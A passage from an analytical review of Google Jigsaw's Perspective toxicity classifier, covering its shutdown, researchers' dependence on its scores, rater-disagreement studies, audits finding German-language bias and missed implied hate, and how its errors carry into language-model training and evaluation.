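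Jigsaw gave two reasons for the closure: AI had advanced, so that "there is now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area", and its own mission had changed. The first is plausible, since general language models can now do the same job, but Jigsaw published no figures to support it. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* describes more than 1,000 partners and almost two billion uses a day, compared with 500 million requests a day in early 2021. These numbers do not suggest that Perspective had fallen out of use, although a busy service can still attract few new customers.

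Jigsaw's new mission is to help people influence decisions that affect them, which its *Building for Agency in the AI Era* calls "structural agency". Jigsaw has supported an AI-assisted town hall in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and a national conversation for the 250th anniversary of the United States.

The closure showed the limits of the multi-polar model, in which partners could decide how to use Perspective and help improve it but had no power to keep it running. The announcement did not mention releasing the models or handing them to another organisation. Publishers that had contributed comments and corrections, and sites whose traffic Jigsaw had stored for training, had no copy of the models they had helped to build.

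Some users could leave Perspective fairly easily. Discourse, a company that makes forum software, had a Perspective plugin that warned writers and flagged posts for moderators. Staff said on the company's support forum that they had been contacting customers who used the plugin and directing them to Discourse's own AI tools, which were cheap and included in every hosting plan. Because Perspective's scoring was separate from how the scores were used, Discourse could replace the classifier and keep similar warnings and flags. A staff member added that language models adapted more flexibly to each community's needs. This comes close to what Adams had hoped to offer, since a forum can describe its rules in words instead of collecting thousands of labelled comments.

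The change was harder for others. One forum operator wrote that Gemini Flash 2.0, a Google language model, was no longer good enough for his community, and that he had basically no toxicity tool except Perspective. A reply recommended a newer version of Gemini. A publisher that followed this advice would still depend on Google, so Perspective's closure does not by itself end the risk that Nechushtai describes. Language models have made it easier to change suppliers, but many suppliers are still large technology companies. In 2021, when Rieder and Skop asked their question, a small site would have had far fewer alternatives.

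### Researchers needed the same score

Rieder and Skop concentrated on publishers and did not examine how much researchers relied on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Eighteen were critiques of the tool, and 83 compared it with other classifiers. In the other 140, researchers used Perspective as a measuring instrument. Fifty of these studied online discussion, 61 evaluated language models, and 29 concerned filtering the text used to train such models.

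Researchers adopted Perspective because it was free, fast and backed by well-known institutions. Each study that used it gave later researchers a reason to do the same, so that their results could be compared. A newspaper can switch to another classifier, and may benefit if the new one makes fewer mistakes, but a researcher who wants to know whether a forum became more toxic between 2019 and 2026 needs the same classifier at both dates, because even a better replacement breaks the comparison.

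The comparison was already unreliable before the closure, because Jigsaw did not announce every update to its models. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text. The prompts were unchanged, but about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49 percent.

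The same rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models in the toxicity section of HELM, a widely used set of tests. A developer who compared a new model's score with an older model's published score could have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in safety.

Hartmann and colleagues preserved some of the evidence by releasing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They identified the texts by record number instead of publishing them, partly to respect the datasets' restrictions, so anyone using the archive must obtain the originals separately. Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on these texts, but not to score new comments or recover what an earlier version of Perspective would have returned.

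In their review, Hartmann and colleagues draw on Rieder and Skop's 2021 study mostly for facts about Perspective API, such as its treatment of comments without context, its brief definitions of attributes and the mismatch between the public definition and the labelling instructions. Rieder and Skop use these details to help explain how a moderation service works, whereas Hartmann and colleagues treat them as reasons to doubt published measurements.

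### Who could run a replacement

Rieder and Skop ended by asking whether industry alliances, publicly funded institutions or civil society organisations could provide moderation services, with several models and providers to choose from. They found Perspective encouraging because it showed that a small team with the right partners could build such a system. But that team had Google's computing power, which a public body would have to find elsewhere, and they did not discuss who would pay.

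Hartmann and colleagues give a more detailed specification, written for researchers, with ten requirements for a successor.

| Requirement | What a successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind each result, and give each version a citable name |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops being suitable |
| Contextuality | Take account of the speaker, the target and earlier messages |
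| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Test each language and report the results separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source, free of any single vendor and separate from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open the model, training data and labelling scheme to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
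| Accountability | Allow continuous independent audits, and publish the findings and the response |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder's exit ends the service |

The governance requirements fit Rieder and Skop's proposal well. Both would take control away from a single company, give affected groups a part in defining the problem, and favor several models over one general measure of toxicity. They differ mainly on stability, because moderators need models that keep up with new slang, while researchers need old versions to remain available. One institution could meet both needs by updating its service and archiving each version, at extra cost.

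A classifier given context about who is speaking could tell a reclaimed slur from an attack, but it would need personal information about the speaker and perhaps the target. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge the privacy risk. Keeping a record of each writer's past behaviour would also come close to the "character judgment" that Jigsaw advised against.

Hartmann and colleagues found no existing classifier that met both of their first two requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's Kaggle contests, so it reproduces Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service has fixed categories, and the company can change the underlying model, so relying on it would recreate the dependence users had on Perspective. Newer open models such as Llama Guard accept a written policy, but Hartmann and colleagues object that this leaves the definition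 to whoever writes the policy. That makes studies hard to compare, though it may be an advantage for a newspaper with its own standards.

The closest precedent Hartmann and colleagues give for a handover is Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models that began inside Meta. In 2022 it moved to MLCommons, a non-profit whose working group on AI risk includes companies, academics and civil society. This arrangement resembles the industry alliance that Rieder and Skop imagined, and it shows that a company can give up a project without shutting it down. But Dynabench did not have to score hundreds of millions of comments a day for publishers, so it is a better precedent for preserving Perspective as a research tool than for running it as a moderation service. Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate what either would cost, and they warn that research grants end before the need for maintenance does.

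## Whose judgement the score expressed: surveys, audits and experiments

Whoever runs a service like Perspective has to decide what counts as toxic. Rieder and Skop use the term "moral engineering" for the work of building such decisions into labels, models and corrections.

### The argument about moral engineering

The argument starts with the labels, which determine what counts as "low-value speech", a term from the legal philosopher Brian Leiter. TOXICITY reflects the judgement of hired workers, and LIKELY_TO_REJECT reflects that of *New York Times* moderators. Each model then applies that judgement to every comment it receives. A "report" button also has fixed categories, but a person still has to read the comment and press the button.

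Rieder and Skop object that the category of toxicity does not distinguish between trolling, intent to harm and justified outrage. For example, a tenant might call her landlord a lying crook after a gas leak, and a troll might call a stranger the same thing for fun. Perspective's scores were based only on the wording, which would be much the same in both comments.

The *Times* and Wikipedia, two early partners, described good discussion as "civil", a word Rieder and Skop find just as ambiguous. Civility can protect marginalised people if it guarantees everyone a share of respect, and the philosopher Étienne Balibar argues that a politics of civility can limit violence and humiliation. But other scholars see civility as an elite project that makes the "rightfully angry" accept their treatment quietly. The political theorist Nancy Fraser adds that polite debate favours people who already know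 its codes. Rieder and Skop don't take a side, but they point out that a classifier must give an angry comment some score, and that any score favours one of these views.

The choice matters more at scale, because if publishers across the internet use the same models, one idea of a healthy conversation could spread to all of them, and it may well be an American one. Rieder and Skop warn that this homogenization of norms is "a potential outcome" if such systems become pervasive, but they don't report that it has happened. Google researchers and university colleagues were also working on "subtle" toxicity, including sarcastic, dismissive and condescending comments.

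Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach argue that even a perfectly accurate classifier would affect groups unequally, because "it will inevitably have to privilege certain formalizations of offence above others". Accuracy here means that the classifier's output matches the labels people gave. If the labellers rated swearing as worse than a politely worded slur against immigrants, a perfectly accurate classifier would rate it as worse too.

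Jigsaw had two good replies. The first was that abuse also silences people, so a site that leaves everything up is still choosing who gets to speak. The second was that Google did not impose one standard, since each site picked its own attributes and thresholds. The value of that freedom depends on how people disagree about toxicity, which researchers have measured.

### How far people disagree

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people in the United States. Each participant rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan on a five-point scale, and five people rated each comment. All five gave the same rating to only 15 percent of the comments. This result overstates everyday disagreement because the researchers chose more of the comments that had divided people in a pilot.

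Some of the disagreement was related to participants' identity and experience. The odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others with otherwise similar answers. If someone outside that group had a 20 percent chance of calling a comment toxic, an LGBTQ+ participant would have about a 29 percent chance. The odds were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content, and 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly, and neither did men and women.

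Ratings also varied with raters' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. People with more traditional values found swearing more offensive, with a weaker correlation of 0.25. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservatives gave posts in African American English higher ratings for both offensiveness and racism. The raters' race made no significant difference to how they judged the dialect.

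Google and Jigsaw employees found much smaller differences between groups. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) had 25,500 news comments rated by three pools: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people in neither group. The LGBTQ pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were only about 4 percent higher than the control pool's, and the African American pool's odds did not differ significantly.

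One likely reason is how Goyal and colleagues chose their raters. A contractor tested candidates on 50 questions with set answers, explained their mistakes and kept the highest scorers. Kumar and colleagues used no such test of judgement. People who have learned the same definition should disagree less, so the moral engineering that Rieder and Skop describe may partly explain the small differences.

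The two groups of raters also disagreed in opposite directions on individual comments, which the averages don't show. One comment sarcastically predicted that a man who had shot two police officers would be called "mentally ill" and not a terrorist because he was white. All five control raters called it toxic, none of the five African American raters did, and Perspective gave it 0.78. Another comment pointedly noted that a news story had left out that a killer was black and his victims white. No control rater called it toxic, but all five African American raters did, and Perspective gave it 0.38.

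These two comments show the limits of Jigsaw's reply about thresholds. A site can choose the score at which it acts, but it can't change the order in which Perspective ranks comments. A forum that shared the African American raters' view would want to flag the comment that scored 0.38 and leave the other alone, but any threshold low enough to flag the first would also flag the second.

Goyal and colleagues picked the examples from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, so the examples are far from typical. The African American and control pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4 percent of all comments. The study had only one control pool, so it can't show how often two groups of similar people would differ that much by chance. But chance alone would not easily explain why 71 percent of these disputed comments mentioned an identity group, compared with about half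 of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly.

Kumar and colleagues also found that, with one threshold for everybody, Perspective correctly predicted what a participant would want filtered only 37 percent of the time. Individual thresholds raised this to 68 percent. This probably overstates the improvement, because the researchers seem to have chosen each person's threshold and measured its accuracy on the same few comments. Separate thresholds for age groups raised accuracy by about a fifth, while thresholds based on politics or LGBTQ+ status did not raise it. People within a group evidently disagree a great deal, so a threshold that suits a community on average will still be wrong for many of its members.

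Acting only on a narrower attribute, such as THREAT, has a similar weakness, because a site's readers may not agree on which comments belong under it. When all five participants agreed that a comment was toxic, they chose identical categories, such as insult or threat, only 0.4 percent of the time.

### Whose view Perspective matched

Kumar and colleagues compared their participants' ratings with Perspective's scores and found that participants judged only about half of the comments scoring 0.9 or more to be toxic. The comparison is a little unfair to Perspective, because a comment counted as toxic only if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic", while Jigsaw's labellers had used a broader definition.

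Of the 100 comments that Perspective overrated most, 82 percent contained swearing that participants did not mind. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, though every rater found it entirely harmless. Of the 100 it underrated most, 39 percent attacked minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. These errors fit the critical view of civility quite well, since Perspective penalised rough language and missed some contempt expressed in cleaner language.

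It is much less clear that Perspective's scores reflected the judgement of particular people. Sap and colleagues found that its scores for anti-Black posts matched the ratings of people with more racist beliefs (a correlation of 0.29) somewhat better than those of people with fewer (0.17), but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Both correlations are weak, and the raters had judged how racist the posts were, which TOXICITY was not designed to measure. Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot, and it does not support their abstract's claim that the scores "inherently reflect only specific beliefs and perspectives".

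All three studies used only American raters. They can show that Americans disagree with one another and with Perspective's scores, but not whether Perspective applied American norms in other countries.

### German tweets and implied hate

A black-box audit can test a system without asking whose opinion is right. The auditor submits chosen texts and studies the scores, without access to the system's internal workings. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) did this in *Toxic Bias* with German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The median toxicity score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 after machine translation into English.

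Translation software might have softened the insults, so the researchers also translated Italian tweets. Translating them into English hardly changed their scores, but translating them into German raised them. Summaries of Wikipedia articles, which are rarely abusive, also scored higher in German than in English. A few exact scores kept recurring in German. The ten most common made up more than 10 percent of all results, which suggests a technical fault.

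A median score of 0.132 is far too low to get a tweet removed, so the practical harm depends on the high scores. Nogara and colleagues simulated a site that automatically removed everything above a threshold. Using the German scores instead of the English ones increased removals by a median of about 430 percent across the thresholds they tried. At a threshold of 0.7, the simulated site removed roughly ten times as many tweets with the German scores. A real site that sent high-scoring tweets to a moderator would mainly have wasted the moderator's time, but researchers who used Perspective to compare countries had no moderator to catch the errors.

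Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, compared Perspective with moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud business. They sent more than five million queries in 2024, using four collections of labelled texts. Perspective's error rates varied enormously between the collections:

| Collection | Kind of text | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful or toxic texts missed |
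|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Long news comments | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| HateXplain | Short, explicit posts | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Implied stereotypes | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| ToxiGen | Implied hate, partly machine-written | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Perspective did best overall on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw itself had published with toxicity labels. It did badly on texts that belittle a group without slurs or swearing, such as a ToxiGen sentence that ties people's worth to the melanin in their skin. It missed more of ToxiGen's hateful texts than any of the other four services did.

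Perspective missed some hateful texts because of where the threshold was set. It had an 83 percent chance of ranking a random hateful text from ToxiGen above a random harmless one, so a site could have caught more by acting on lower scores, though with more false alarms. Jigsaw also built TOXICITY to find comments that might drive people away, which is a different task from finding hate speech. But a site that relied on it to protect minorities would have missed much of the hate speech they had to read.

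Perspective compared well with the other services on identity terms. In a sample of wrongly flagged texts, the researchers attributed 6 percent of Perspective's errors to an identity term in an otherwise neutral sentence, compared with 15 to 27 percent for the other services. This is consistent with Jigsaw's repair of its training data having worked, though an outside audit can't confirm the reason. Swapping in a term for LGBTQIA+ people still raised the average score at all five services, including Perspective.

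### Does toxicity make people leave?

In defining toxicity, Jigsaw assumes that toxic comments drive people out of discussions. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). According to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), a summary by one of the researchers, 742 people installed a browser extension that tracked their use of Facebook, X and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts from a randomly chosen group of them.

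People who saw less toxic content spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements. Their own posts also became less toxic. A further survey experiment suggested that toxicity arouses curiosity. *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* concludes that engagement and welfare "are not necessarily aligned".

The experiment is good evidence against the commercial promise that a cleaner site will always be busier. It does not refute Jigsaw's premise, which is about participation. If a quarrel keeps ten readers on a page for five extra minutes each but leads one woman not to post her comment, time spent rises by 50 minutes even though the discussion has lost a participant. The experiment also could not include anyone whom abuse had already driven off the sites.

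Evidence about participation points the other way. Nogara and colleagues cite a study of 57 million comments to volunteer editors on six language editions of Wikipedia, which found that toxic comments reduced the editors' activity. Editing an encyclopedia is much closer than scrolling to what Jigsaw had in mind. But one of the six languages was German, so any part of the result that relied on Perspective's German scores needs checking.

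The trade-off between toxicity and engagement may also depend on what a site does besides hiding posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit through a browser extension, which 9,386 people kept for at least a week. The study reported less polarization without a loss of engagement. Polarization is different from toxicity, but the result makes it harder to assume that every improvement reduces engagement.

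*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which people shared fewer toxic posts. This was more because they viewed fewer posts overall than because they became less likely to share the toxic ones they saw.

### The score inside language models

Perspective's judgements also affected people who had never posted a comment. Developers of language models used Perspective to filter high-scoring passages out of training text, and researchers used it to grade the trained models' output, as in the RealToxicityPrompts test.

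Using Perspective to filter training data or to test a model's output carries over its mistakes, and using it for both can hide them. Suppose a developer filters a collection that contains 1,000 passages of implied hate, and Perspective misses them at the rate it did on ToxiGen. About 750 would stay in the training data. If the trained model then writes 100 similar sentences during testing, Perspective would flag about 25. The developer would miss the rest because the test uses the same tool that failed to filter out the original passages.

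False alarms also go unnoticed. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research in which Perspective was more likely to give high scores to comments in African American English. A filter with this fault removes harmless writing in the dialect, so a model trained on the filtered text learns to produce less of it. The model's toxicity score then improves, although it may only have become worse at writing in the dialect.

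Human raters can break this circle because they don't share the tool's weaknesses. Nogara and colleagues cite *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), by Johannes Welbl and colleagues, as evidence that Perspective's scores differ from human labels. They also mention a hate speech classifier for English, German and Hindi that used Perspective's scores as part of its input. It could have inherited the German fault, and its users would have had little reason to suspect this.

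### Errors and disagreements

Rieder and Skop consider the terms "accuracy" and "bias" too limiting to describe what machine moderation does, since both can suggest that a neutral answer exists and the model has missed it. They are right about the comment on the man who shot two police officers, because two groups of raters read it in opposite ways and a developer who calls either reading "accurate" has taken a side.

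By contrast, "bias" is an accurate word for the German scores. Probably nobody at Jigsaw decided that German speakers deserve stricter moderation, and there is no moral reason to rate a tweet as more toxic once it has been translated. The word is also useful in practice, because a German publisher could show Jigsaw the two medians and ask for a correction, whereas a complaint about the politics of civility is much harder to act on.

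Audits and case studies also have different limitations. Nogara and colleagues measured the German gap but could not explain it. Rieder and Skop's case study can't explain it either, because they found no information about the German training data.

Rieder and Skop noticed that Jigsaw's identity terms did not include class, but they could not say whether the omission harmed anyone. Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit also left class out, comparing eight groups defined by ethnicity, religion, gender, sexuality or disability. An audit can find disparities only between the groups it compares, and reading the documents is one way to find groups that have been overlooked.
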